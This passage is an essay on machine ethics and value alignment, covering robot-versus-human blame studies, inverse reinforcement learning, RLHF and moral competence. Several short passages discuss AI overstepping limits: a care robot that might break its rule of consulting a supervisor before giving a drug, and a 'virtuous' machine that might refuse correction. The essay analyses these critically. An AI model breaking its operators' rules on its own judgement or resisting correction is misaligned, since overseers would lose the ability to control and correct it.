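His defence would be that concealment filters out bias. Orchestras hold auditions behind a screen for this reason, and the anti-AI bias that Garcia and colleagues found suggests that machines should be judged behind one too. But an audition panel judges how well each violinist plays without trying to guess which one is the woman, and a player who sounds like nobody else can still get the job. The screen is therefore enough to make the judging fair, and also requiring the machine to go undetected makes imitation part of the test again.

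Going undetected can even conflict with the standard the machine is supposed to meet, since a machine that falsely claims to have a mother breaks an ordinary norm of conversation. Estrada would lose little by dropping the remark about going undetected, since he defines the FPTT only by shared standards.

### When equal standards are too low

Estrada accepts that people may hold driverless cars to stricter safety standards than human drivers. He classes this as a failure of fair play, but says such a failure is not necessarily unethical and may not need correcting. It only shows that people are using more than one standard for the same task. This is sensible, but it makes fair play much weaker than a rule requiring equal standards, because people only have to notice the difference and ask whether there is a good reason for it.

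Sometimes there is. Suppose that 1% of couriers never learn to give way to people with white canes. A city with 10,000 couriers would have about 100 who are dangerous in this way. Now suppose that delivery software has the same 1% chance of the same fault, and that the city has 10,000 robots running identical software. The expected number of dangerous robots is also 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. An inspector could reasonably accept that risk for each courier and reject it for the software. (Identical software does have one advantage, which is that a single update could repair every robot.)

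Machines' greater power is another reason. Employers let people work unsupervised partly because one person can do only so much damage in an afternoon, but they cannot rely on that limit with a machine that works a thousand times faster.

Tests designed for people also leave out whatever testers can assume about people. A driving test can be short because the examiner can assume the candidate knows that a child may follow a ball into the road. He can't assume this about a machine, which could pass the same test and still drive worse than the test is meant to allow. Few job interviewers ask the same question in five wordings, but Libert and colleagues' results suggest that employers should do so when assessing a language model. Holding machines to the same standard can therefore require a different test, which might include inspecting their reasoning, as Arnold and Scheutz want.

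### The repairman and the robot

The FPTT also assumes that people have a standard for human conduct that they could extend to machines. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to directly compare people's moral judgements of humans and robots.

Two online experiments with 316 participants in total used a scenario in which a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will crash into a wall. Someone at a control switch can divert it onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there. The one at the switch was a repairman for some participants and an advanced repair robot for others.

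Participants expected the robot to sacrifice the one miner more strongly than they expected it of the repairman. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a follow-up study, give figures from the 2015 work for how many participants thought each choice was wrong, and for how much they blamed whoever made it on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | Diverting is wrong | Not diverting is wrong | Blame for diverting | Blame for not diverting |
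|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
| Robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |

This double standard is not a simple prejudice against machines, because participants judged the robot more harshly than a person when it did nothing but more leniently when it acted.

The difference between how people judge humans and robots depends on the details of the scenario. In the follow-up, 199 people read a version in which hitting the single miner slows the train, so that his death is the means of saving the others. About 36% thought diverting the train was wrong and 16% thought not diverting it was wrong, and these judgments did not differ between the human and the robot. The new version also put more stress on saving lives, so Scheutz and Malle cannot be sure which change mattered.

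Participants in the follow-up judged one agent and then the other. Of those who judged the repairman first, 14% thought it wrong of him to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who judged him after the robot. The groups were small, but the difference is a problem for fair play, because if thinking about a machine changes what people expect of a person, the human standard is not a stable one to judge machines by.

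Later studies mostly find that the difference lies in blame. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that both Japanese and US participants blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews another study by Komatsu and others, which found no difference in judgements of wrongness. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) summarizes thirteen more studies, published by Malle's group in 2025, in which people held humans and robots to similar norms but blamed humans less for doing nothing.

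Turing had complained about a lack of mercy toward machines, and the evidence of a double standard is strongest there. People may deserve some of the extra mercy they get. A repairman has seconds to decide and would have to live with having killed someone, which as far as anyone knows the robot would not. It could therefore be fair to expect the same conduct from both and still blame them differently.

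Chen and Xie's own experiment raises a harder problem. In August 2025 they gave the mine scenario to 1,002 US adults. For the repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible to divert the train, and the same share thought so for the robot. When the description added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the robot's figure dropped to 61.8%, and the share who thought it *should* divert the train dropped from 78.7% to 68.3%. Another group judged the engineers, and 65.3% of that group thought the engineers should program the robot to divert the train.

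Chen and Xie suggest that programming the robot turns a tragic exception into a standing rule, or that people object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Either way, it is not obvious which human the FPTT should compare the robot with. The repairman faces one emergency, while the engineers have time to think and are writing a policy for every future one. Similarly, a courier who squeezes past a pedestrian on a busy day is doing something different from a company that programs 10,000 robots to do so.

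Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in which humans and machines interact. They found that people blamed whoever broke a norm, human or machine, to the same degree, but when participants blamed one party more, they blamed the other less. If the same happens between a robot and the company that owns it, people who judge the robot as they would a person may blame the company less than they should for an accident. Agency law has a partial remedy, since it often makes principals liable for what their agents do.

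### Reasons for a different standard

Fair play is still a useful place to start. A city that wants to regulate delivery robots can begin with what it expects of human couriers, and ask anyone who wants a different standard to give a reason. It would be enough that a robot has 10,000 identical copies, but not merely that it is a machine. This approach would catch plain prejudice for or against machines, including the habit of forgiving a machine for something that would get a person sacked.

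Judging machines by the standards used for people works less well where those standards are bad. If salespeople routinely pressure confused customers, equal treatment would allow a machine to do the same. The approach also helps little with a machine that does a job no person does, such as a guardrail that checks millions of answers a day, because there is no human standard for that job.

Turing's request that machines have contact with people is also harder to meet for a delivery robot than for a chess program. A chess program can learn from its opponent's moves what is legal, and from the result who won. A robot that watches couriers will see some wait behind a slow pedestrian and others push past, but it still has to find out which of them are doing the job properly.

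## What cannot be learned about values from behaviour alone

A robot that watches couriers has only their behaviour to learn from. Stuart Russell and others have suggested that AI systems could learn human values in much the same way, through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, the second of the two papers that puzzled Estrada, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use examples small enough to check by hand to argue that IRL is not enough by itself.

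In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives points for each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as many points as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from a record of the situations someone was in, what they did, and what happened next. It assumes some link between rewards and actions, usually that people mostly choose what earns them more, and looks for a reward function that explains the record. A machine can then maximize that function in situations where nobody has shown it what to do.

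Economists have long done something similar, for instance when they infer what workers want from the jobs they accept. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that a standard model in economics and a standard model in IRL are the same model under different names. In both, the chance of an action rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

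Here *Q(s,a)* is the value to the person of taking action *a* in situation *s*, including its consequences. When patients refuse their medicine, the carer from earlier asks why 95 times out of 100. Her odds of asking are 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9, so the learner infers that asking is worth about 2.9 points more to her than not asking.

### Learning from thieves

In the first example, a shopper with $50 is looking at a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to them. Buying it is worth 60 − 30 = 30. A thief loses 100 if the shop catches them, which happens with probability *p*. Stealing the trinket is therefore worth 60 − 100*p* on average, which is more than buying it whenever *p* is below 0.3.

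(This assumes that a thief keeps the trinket even when caught. If the shop takes it back, stealing is worth 60 − 160*p* and pays only when *p* is below about 0.19. The example also charges 0.1 points for each step spent in the shop, which hardly changes either threshold.)

An ordinary reinforcement learner in a badly guarded shop will learn to steal. Arnold and colleagues conclude that a machine that performs inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on shoppers who behave this way will learn to steal too. They acknowledge that any method of learning morality by observation has this problem, but think it is worse with IRL because people can't easily correct the result by talking to the machine.

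In a sense IRL has worked perfectly here, since it has recovered what the thieves wanted. Learning from better-behaved shoppers would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the shop catches half of all thieves, so that stealing is worth only 10 and everybody buys. Some shoppers buy because they are afraid of the guard. Others have a conscience, which would take away another 50 points if they stole, whether or not the guard noticed. Both groups leave the same record. In a shop that catches one thief in ten, a machine that has learned the first group's rewards will steal, because stealing is worth 50 to it, while a machine with the second group's rewards will buy, because stealing is worth nothing to it.

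The argument doesn't depend on whether the shoppers or the machine are moral agents. The shoppers could be very simple programs. It does require a standard by which stealing is wrong, and the record doesn't contain one.

### Taking turns

The next example shows that IRL can fail even if everyone it observes behaves well. Arnold and colleagues describe the example's three states abstractly, but they could be two patients' rooms (*s*₀ and *s*₂) and the corridor between them (*s*₁). A carer visits the patients in turn. From either room she can only go into the corridor. From there she should go to *s*₂ if she has just left *s*₀, and to *s*₀ if she has just left *s*₂.

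IRL searches for a reward function that gives points for each move, such as going from the corridor into *s*₂, regardless of what came before. For any such reward function, some fixed policy earns at least as much as every other way of behaving. A fixed policy always does the same thing in the same place, so in the corridor it always turns the same way. Whatever the points, alternating directions can therefore at best tie with the best fixed policy, as it would if every move earned zero.

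According to Arnold and colleagues, a fixed policy breaks the norms half the time. This is right if an evaluator compares the policy's choices with those of a carer who takes turns correctly, because she enters the corridor from each room equally often. A robot running by itself can do worse, because its own choices determine which room it comes from next. If it always chooses *s*₂, every choice after its first visit there is wrong, because it is always coming from *s*₂.

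Choosing at random helps, but not much. Suppose the robot goes to *s*₂ with probability *x* each time. It fails when it visits the same patient twice running, which happens at a rate of

$$x^2 + (1-x)^2.$$

The rate is 1 for a fixed choice, 0.58 if *x* is 0.7, and never less than one half.

The designer can solve the problem with one bit of memory, which splits the corridor into two states, "just left *s*₀" and "just left *s*₂". A point for each visit to the other patient is then enough to make taking turns the best policy. But IRL uses the states the designer gives it and doesn't reveal that the corridor needs splitting, a step Arnold and colleagues call "moral splitting". The designer could instead have the robot record its entire history, but then it would never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned unless something grouped morally similar histories together.

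In the corridor it is obvious what to remember, but a robot in someone's home could remember what was on television, how long ago breakfast was, and what the woman said yesterday about feeling dizzy. Choosing among these requires a sense of what matters morally, which is part of moral competence, but the designer can supply it, so the robot need not have it. The mathematics does not involve morality and would apply equally to a machine that takes parcels from two conveyor belts in turn.

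Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that this kind of failure is quite general. Some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, cannot be expressed by any reward function that ignores history. Similarly, a delivery robot might be allowed to keep left on every pavement or keep right on every pavement, but not to mix the two. If both habits earn the maximum reward, then left and right must be equally good on each pavement, so a mixture earns the maximum too. When Abel and colleagues tested randomly chosen tasks in small environments, some were inexpressible under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

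### Norms as constraints

Arnold and colleagues propose a hybrid system that learns from rewards but also has explicit norms. A simple norm makes some action or outcome obligatory, permissible or forbidden when a condition holds. The machine first finds the options that satisfy the norms as well as possible, and then picks the most rewarding of those.

They illustrate this with a grid of nine squares that has a goal in each upper corner. The left goal is easier to reach and may be worth more, but going there is immoral for some reason. Suppose the left goal is worth 10 points and is two steps away, the right goal is worth 8 and is four steps away, and each step subtracts a point. Going left earns 8 points and going right earns 4, so an ordinary learner goes left. If the designer adds a norm forbidding the upper-left square, the machine learns the best route to the right goal instead.

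A 5-point penalty for entering the upper-left square would have the same effect, but only while it exceeded the gain from entering. If the left goal were worth 20 points, the machine would go there despite the penalty, whereas the norm would still stop it. In the shop, a norm against leaving without paying would prevent theft even without a guard.

Norms can also cover sequences of events. Designers can write them in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next", to require the robot to alternate between patients. A machine with norms can avoid some actions, such as stabbing people, without first learning by experiment that it shouldn't do them.

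The norms still have to come from somewhere. Arnold and colleagues suggest that people could teach them in ordinary language, or that a machine could infer them from examples of acceptable and unacceptable sequences of actions. In the second case, somebody has to say which examples are acceptable, and a thief might label them differently from a shopkeeper. The hybrid therefore deals with the corridor and gives people rules that they can read and correct, but it doesn't relieve them of choosing the values. Nor does following the rules make the machine a moral agent. (Arnold and colleagues also argue that ethical conduct involves intentions, reasons and counterfactuals, and that part of their case comes closer to requiring the capacities of an agent.)

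### Opposite preferences behind the same conduct

We can infer that asking is worth 2.9 points to the carer only if we assume that she usually does what she prefers. She might instead hate asking, but be so bad at acting on her preferences that she asks 95% of the time. Or she might have no preference and ask out of habit. These explanations are less plausible, but they fit the record equally well.

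Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p(R)*. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that connects them. In particular, if −*p* is a planner that treats rewards as penalties and penalties as rewards, then

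$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

So someone who competently pursues what they want behaves exactly like someone with the opposite wants who gets everything backwards.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that it doesn't help. The backwards explanation is hardly any longer than the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as one on which the carer gets a point for whatever she does and so never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation would have to specify the strength of every human bias, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That makes it long, so a preference for simplicity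 would count against it. (Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable programming language.)

Watching the carer for longer would not help, since the proof already assumes the learner can predict everything she does. Seeing her in more situations might not help either. The argument also holds if each state includes her whole history, so memory makes no difference.

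The learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. People regularly work out what others want, and often agree with one another about it, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

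Psychologists need normative assumptions to discover how rational people are, because showing that someone has made a mistake requires some idea of what the person was trying to do. The theorem therefore shows that designers have to supply some normative assumptions, but it doesn't rule out machines learning human values.

This result does not presuppose moral agency either. For example, a chess program that aims to win and picks the best moves for that goal plays the same moves as one that aims to lose and picks the worst moves for that goal. The theorem assumes that a person's wants can be separated from how they choose, and that a reward function can represent those wants. Some moral philosophers would dispute both assumptions, but these concern the person being observed and don't imply anything about whether the machine could be a moral agent.

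### Partial identifiability

Even if the designer makes the right assumption about how people choose, some ambiguity about people's rewards will remain, which researchers call *partial identifiability*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what could not be determined even from unlimited data of various kinds.

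Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For example, a robot might get a bonus for entering a room and a slightly larger penalty for leaving it. This would change its rewards without changing which behaviour was best. If the only aim is to find the best behaviour in the environment where the learning took place, it often doesn't matter which of the possible reward functions the learner picks.

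Not knowing which outcomes a person values can matter a great deal when a robot moves to a new setting. If a carer offers tablets to a woman who accepts half the time, a robot watching the carer may learn only the average value of making an offer, say 2 points. An acceptance could be worth 6 points and a refusal −2, or the other way round. If the robot then works for a man who refuses nine times in ten, the first set of values makes an offer worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.2 points. The second makes it worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.2 points, so the robot will keep offering him tablets because it values his refusals.

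Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever actions have different consequences in the new environment, data with this kind of ambiguity does not limit what the learned reward could be. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which seems reasonable for tablets. They suggest that learners could use data from several environments to reduce the ambiguity. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), many researchers have ignored partial identifiability because it was harmless in their applications, and problems appeared when others tried to reuse a learned reward elsewhere.

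The designer's assumption about how people choose will also be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that a complete account of how human preferences lead to behaviour would solve many of the main problems of psychology. Most IRL methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate, but behavioural research suggests that people are disproportionately drawn to immediate rewards. A learner that assumes a constant rate may wrongly infer that someone who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist does not mind toothache.

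It therefore matters whether a small error in the model of behaviour leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate identify conditions under which the common models tolerate errors. They also cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but these errors shrank as the models improved, which is somewhat encouraging because nobody will ever have a perfect model. How much accuracy a designer needs depends on the machine's purpose. A machine that is supposed to serve a carer's interests needs the right account of her motives, while one that only has to imitate her can have the wrong account as long as it behaves correctly.

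### What language models change

Language models have largely overcome the memory problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far and each action adds another word or part of a word. If the robot's log is part of that text, it shows which patient the robot saw last, and nobody has to split the corridor by hand. Language models also handle new text all the time, although Arnold and colleagues worried that a machine with a full history could not generalize because it would never meet the same state twice.

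However, models do not always generalize correctly. The models that changed their choices after Libert and colleagues' rewording had all the information they needed but grouped the cases badly. The text also has a maximum length and contains only what somebody has put there.

Developers have also switched to learning from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Sun and van der Schaar treat this as part of inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says it is not an inverse problem in that sense, because the aim is not to explain observed behaviour. The disagreement is partly about names, since in both cases the learner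 infers a hidden reward from people's choices and has to assume something about how they choose.

Learning from people's judgements is an improvement on learning from their behaviour alone, because people often judge better than they act. Someone who steals trinkets from a shop can still say that a response encouraging theft is the worse one, and a carer who sometimes forgets to ask can say that she should have asked. The improvement is smaller if the judges share the fault, as they would if they all thought that stealing from large shops was fine.

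The usual model of these comparisons resembles the one for the carer. If responses A and B have rewards *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ, a person prefers A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

If people prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, A's reward is about 1.1 points higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that only this difference can be learned, so rewards of 1.1 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 101.1 and 100. This doesn't matter for choosing between responses, but a developer might also want to know how much the value of a response varies, perhaps because people disagree about it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, in its model, comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread, but judgements of whether each response meets two fixed standards can.

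More seriously, the learner still can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Suppose A flatters the reader and B is more accurate. People may prefer A because they value flattery, or they may want accurate answers and mistake A's confident praise for accuracy. Either would produce the same 75%. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here as it did to the carer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same connection to Hume, and describes preference rankings as records of what someone clicked in a particular context.

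Which option people click depends partly on what they believe the AI can do, and developers may not have those beliefs in mind. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing these beliefs changed people's preferences. For example, a person might prefer that a delivery robot take the short route beside a busy road if they think it steers well, and the long route if they don't. If a developer trains a clumsy robot on the preference for the short route, it may steer into traffic.

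### Answers without preferences

A person who compares two responses may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In a 1964 study, many people gave almost unrelated answers when researchers later repeated the same political questions. Other people form a preference on the spot, and it can change with the wording, as when people react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate.

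Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two human feedback datasets. When they removed the answers of the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They accept that people often have real preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better, and they do not want developers to abandon RLHF.

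These figures show that the choice of judges makes a large difference, but not that the remaining judges were right. People who answer consistently might have stricter or more lenient views about harm. Consistency also can't reveal that two people mean different things by a word. One may reliably call responses helpful because they are informative, and another because they are comforting. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* makes the related criticism that current methods treat preferences as universal and fixed.

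This limit rests on empirical facts about human psychology, not on a proof that could presuppose moral agency. It would disappear if everyone had stable opinions about everything. A model that gives the feedback in place of a person may answer more consistently, but its standards came from its own training, so the developer still has to ask where the standards in that training came from.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) return to learning from examples in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They derive a reward from expert responses by finding what distinguishes them from the model's own attempts. The reward uses a small number of features of each response, so people can read it more easily than an ordinary reward model, which partly answers Arnold and colleagues' complaint that IRL is opaque. They report improvements in language models and also use the method to adapt responses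 to different audiences. However, somebody has to choose the features and the experts. The method may reward the wrong thing if nobody includes a feature for honesty, or if the experts are good at persuading confused customers to buy upgrades.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the range of possible rewards by focusing on cases that the learned reward gets wrong, and claims a provable gain. The method is useful for reconstructing what a model's training rewarded. It can't show whether the training should have rewarded those things, because a case counts as a failure only if the learned reward disagrees with the preferences people gave.

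## Which capacities of a moral agent alignment may need

The limits on learning values from behaviour hold whether or not the machine is a moral agent. In the same paper, Arnold and colleagues make another argument that comes closer to requiring moral agency. They say that people consider intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals when judging each other's conduct. A record of behaviour doesn't directly contain any of these.

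### Opening a fire hydrant

In their example, a man opens the valve on a fire hydrant. A passer-by sees only a man with a wrench and water pouring into the street.

Suppose the water soaks some children playing nearby. The neighbours will judge the soaking differently if the man intended to cool the children down than if he intended to fill a hose and soaked them as a side effect. They may also want to know his reasons. He wants water to put out a fire, and he wants to put out the fire to save a house. A neighbour who knows this can tell him about another hydrant closer to the house.

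The city may have restricted water use because of a drought, and that norm conflicts with the norm of putting out fires. Norms also differ in how much they require. Some work like taboos, which people satisfy just by not breaking them. Others, such as kindness to children, have no upper limit. Someone can meet that norm by helping a child who has fallen over, or go far beyond it by finding homes for hundreds of refugee families.

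Finally, the neighbours may wonder whether he would still have opened the hydrant if a bucket of water had been enough. If they learn that he would have, they can better predict what he will do next time.

A machine that had only watched people open hydrants on hot days might learn to do the same, even during a drought. It could also mistake conflicting behaviour for a sign that people are following different norms. When a patient is in pain, one carer may call a nurse while another rushes over to hold the patient's hand, but both are following the norm of attending to someone in pain.

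Arnold and colleagues argue, roughly, that people can only live and work with a machine if they can judge and correct its actions as it performs them. To do that, people need access to its intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals. A machine that has merely inferred a reward from behaviour gives them no way to find or change these things. They conclude that the machine should represent norms explicitly and reason with them, which would make it what Moor calls an explicit ethical agent.

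The last step is the doubtful one, because people may be able to get reasons from someone other than the machine. If a delivery robot stops at every dropped kerb, a pedestrian can ask the manufacturer why. The manufacturer can answer if its designers foresaw the situation. If they did not, only the machine could give a reason, so the argument is much stronger for machines that work in open settings.

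Even then, it supports the capacities more than the format. A language model can discuss the hydrant's intentions, reasons, norms and counterfactuals at length without containing a readable list of norms. (Whether what it writes has anything to do with what it would do is another matter.)

### Repairing a robot's rules

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues for explicit norms. He starts with a robot that has a rule to perform an action in a situation where that action is wrong, then tries to fix the problem without explicit norms.

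1. The designer gives the robot a list of forbidden actions. Now it does nothing, and sometimes doing nothing is also wrong.
2. The designer adds "doing nothing" to the list and tells the robot to choose the best permitted action. But in some situations every option is on the list.
3. The designer lets it choose the most useful option in those cases. But what is most useful to the robot's task may not be what does the least harm.
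4. The designer includes moral costs in the calculation of usefulness. They now have to be compared with all the other costs.

Scheutz's example of the last problem is a robot that finds a badly wounded person. It could carry him to hospital, or it could call for help and wait, which uses less energy. Suppose carrying him earns 50 more moral points than waiting, because it is better for him, but loses 60 points for the extra energy, so the robot waits. The designer could multiply the moral points by ten, but then the robot might run down its battery to carry someone with a sprained ankle.

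The difficulty is real, but it doesn't prove that no calculation could work. A designer could make the weight depend on how serious the injury is. Scheutz would reply that the designer has to keep adding such conditions, and that in an open world the robot will meet situations they don't yet cover.

Scheutz also describes a care robot whose problem is harder than refused medicine. An elderly woman who can barely move wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving her any drug, but the connection is down. Scheutz stipulates that the robot knows the drug would be harmless. A human carer would consider how bad the pain was and whether she could later justify breaking the rule, and her empathy would affect what she did. Scheutz concludes that a robot needs to reason about duties, norms and values in something like the same way.

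Many alignment researchers would be nervous about a robot that reasoned its way to giving her the drug. In practice, the robot would only believe that the drug is harmless, and the rule exists for cases where such beliefs are wrong. But a robot that failed to see the problem would be worse, because it might report that it couldn't reach the supervisor and then carry on with its other tasks. One that saw the problem could keep trying to reach the supervisor, phone the woman's son or call a doctor. The robot therefore needs to be able to recognize a moral problem, even if its makers don't authorize it to solve the problem alone.

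### From values to virtue

Wallach and Vallor (2020) argue in *Moral machines* that AI at or above the human level can be assured to be safe and beneficial only if it embodies something like virtue or moral character, which they consider a better long-term goal than value alignment. Researchers who worry about superintelligent AI tend to write about utility functions, system goals, preferences and optimization. These concepts suit computers, but in their view have no ethical significance of their own. A utility function, for example, can rank quantities of paperclips as easily as acts of kindness.

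A virtue is a settled disposition to notice what a situation calls for and respond well. An honest person doesn't need a list of when to be honest. Such dispositions are attractive for a machine that will face situations its makers did not foresee, but they require many capacities. Wallach has described the faculties besides reasoning that people use to make moral decisions, including emotions, empathy, an understanding of what others are thinking, and having a body in a world shared with others.

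In a related criticism of optimization, The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* attributes much of the puzzlement about alignment to the assumption that a mature AI would score outcomes and do whatever produced the highest total. Under the alternative, which the essay calls *eudaimonic rationality*, an agent tries to increase the amount of good action in the world specifically by acting well. A carer who reasons this way and wants more kindness in her nursing home would not humiliate one patient to shock her colleagues into being kinder to the rest. The essay argues that the interests of people who think this way are nearly impossible to translate into a utility function for a machine that optimizes outcomes.

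This is a reason to expect trouble from machines that only maximize, but it does not establish Wallach and Vallor's "only if". A cook can make good rice by controlling temperature, which has no culinary significance in itself, and engineers might similarly get good conduct from concepts that are not ethical. The "only if" also rules out designs meant to achieve safety by limiting what a machine does or by keeping it open to correction. Those designs have problems, but defending the "only if" requires showing that none of them can work.

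A virtuous machine might also refuse correction, as a good nurse might refuse an order, so its makers would first need to know that it was virtuous rather than stubborn.

### Language

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He treats alignment as a case of the principal-agent problem from economics, which can arise whenever one party acts on another's behalf. For example, a chief executive may pay bonuses to managers instead of dividends to shareholders, or a grocer may pack the oldest lettuce for an online order.

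LaCroix thinks the underlying problem in these cases is unequal information, even though they look like conflicts of values. If the shareholders knew everything the chief executive knew and did, they could write a contract that made it in her interest to do what they wanted. So a conflict of values is not enough to cause the problem, and it isn't necessary either. Suppose a person picks a number from one to ten, a machine guesses it, and both win a prize if the guess is right. Their goals are the same, but the machine will fail nine times out of ten unless the person tells it the number.

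In an earlier draft, *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), LaCroix sets out the argument in numbered steps. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Principal-agent problems are mainly problems of unequal information.
2. Value alignment problems have the same structure.
3. Solving such problems requires a way to transfer information, and the more complex the problem, the richer the means of transfer has to be.
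4. Language is a uniquely rich means of transferring information.
5. So sufficiently complex alignment problems require language.

Language is rich largely because it is *compositional*: people can combine a limited stock of words into endless new expressions whose meanings depend on the parts. Suppose a care robot must understand instructions that combine one of ten medicines, one of ten times of day and one of ten conditions, such as "only if she has eaten". A system with a separate signal for each instruction would need 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 signals, whereas a compositional one needs 30 words and a little grammar. If the instructions must also name one of ten patients, the numbers rise to 10,000 and 40. A compositional system can also understand a combination that nobody has used before.

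Language also makes learning faster, because a machine could ask people questions instead of watching and waiting for them to do something informative. Waiting could take too long when the stakes are high.

LaCroix finds further support in how people raise children. Parents have always produced agents of human-level intelligence whose values may differ from their own and whom they can't fully control, yet they usually pass on even subtle norms. The draft adds that infants help others from about 14 months, while categorical moral judgements seem to appear only at around three, as language develops. This is suggestive, but children also develop in many other ways between one and three.

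In 2022 LaCroix called the premise about language "perhaps" the most contentious, but in 2024 he called the equivalent claim "uncontroversial". The first premise looks weaker. A contract can control the chief executive because she wants money and the courts will enforce what she signed. If a very powerful machine announced that it was about to turn a city into paperclips, the residents would have all the information they needed and still no way to stop it. LaCroix accepts that his claim about contracts holds in an idealized economic model and may not hold outside it.

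His more modest conclusion, that language is highly valuable for aligning values, is much easier to accept, and the tablets are enough to show it.

In LaCroix's view, language models have not met his condition, because they have learned the form of language without its meaning, which competent readers supply themselves. But he also says that solving some alignment problems requires no more than a functional understanding of language. A robot that hears "not before breakfast" and changes its schedule accordingly seems to understand enough for that purpose.

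The draft raises the possibility that people will be unable to align a machine robustly until after they have built one they can't control. This could happen if alignment requires language and if mastering language is about as hard as building human-level AI, as Nick Bostrom has suggested it may be. AI systems have since become fluent in conversation without gaining every other human ability. This makes Bostrom's suggestion less plausible, unless LaCroix is right that such systems don't really have language.

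None of this requires a moral agent. Con artists can be very good with language, and LaCroix does not claim that language is sufficient for alignment. He identifies it as a capacity that human moral agents happen to rely on, and engineers could want it in a machine for that reason alone.

### Testing for competence

Several research groups now try to measure moral competence in language models. MINT Research Lab's *Alignment is normative competence in action* makes the connection with alignment in its title. The lab, at Johns Hopkins University, divides good moral reasoning into four parts. In the case of the woman in pain, they would be:

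- *Sensitivity.* The model notices her expression and the lost connection among many details that don't matter, such as what is on television.
- *Grounding.* It connects those features to reasons. Her pain is a reason to act, and the risk of a mistake is a reason to consult someone.
- *Justification.* It gets from the reasons to a verdict.
- *Coherence.* The verdict fits its other judgements, so that it doesn't treat her son differently in the same position without a reason.

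The lab mostly avoids scoring a model's verdict, since reasonable people disagree about it. A model that would give her the painkiller and one that would wait could both score well.

The lab's overview describes eight projects, on subjects from insurance claims to military targeting, but reports no results. One project is about whether alignment training damages moral reasoning. This is a good question, because a model that has learned to comply or refuse by habit may stop taking the details of a case into account. The lab also acknowledges that incompetence is easier to show than competence.

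Kilov and colleagues, who include the lab's director, Seth Lazar, found three faults in earlier tests. Researchers had relied on ready-made scenarios that point out what matters, scored verdicts instead of reasoning, and rarely checked whether a model knew when it needed more information. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which examines models as moral assistants, also criticizes scoring verdicts instead of reasoning, and argues that nobody can claim a model has moral reasoning ability without evaluating its reasoning. In Kilov and colleagues' experiments, models generally did better than ordinary people on standard scenarios, but several did worse than people when the researchers buried the important features among irrelevant details.

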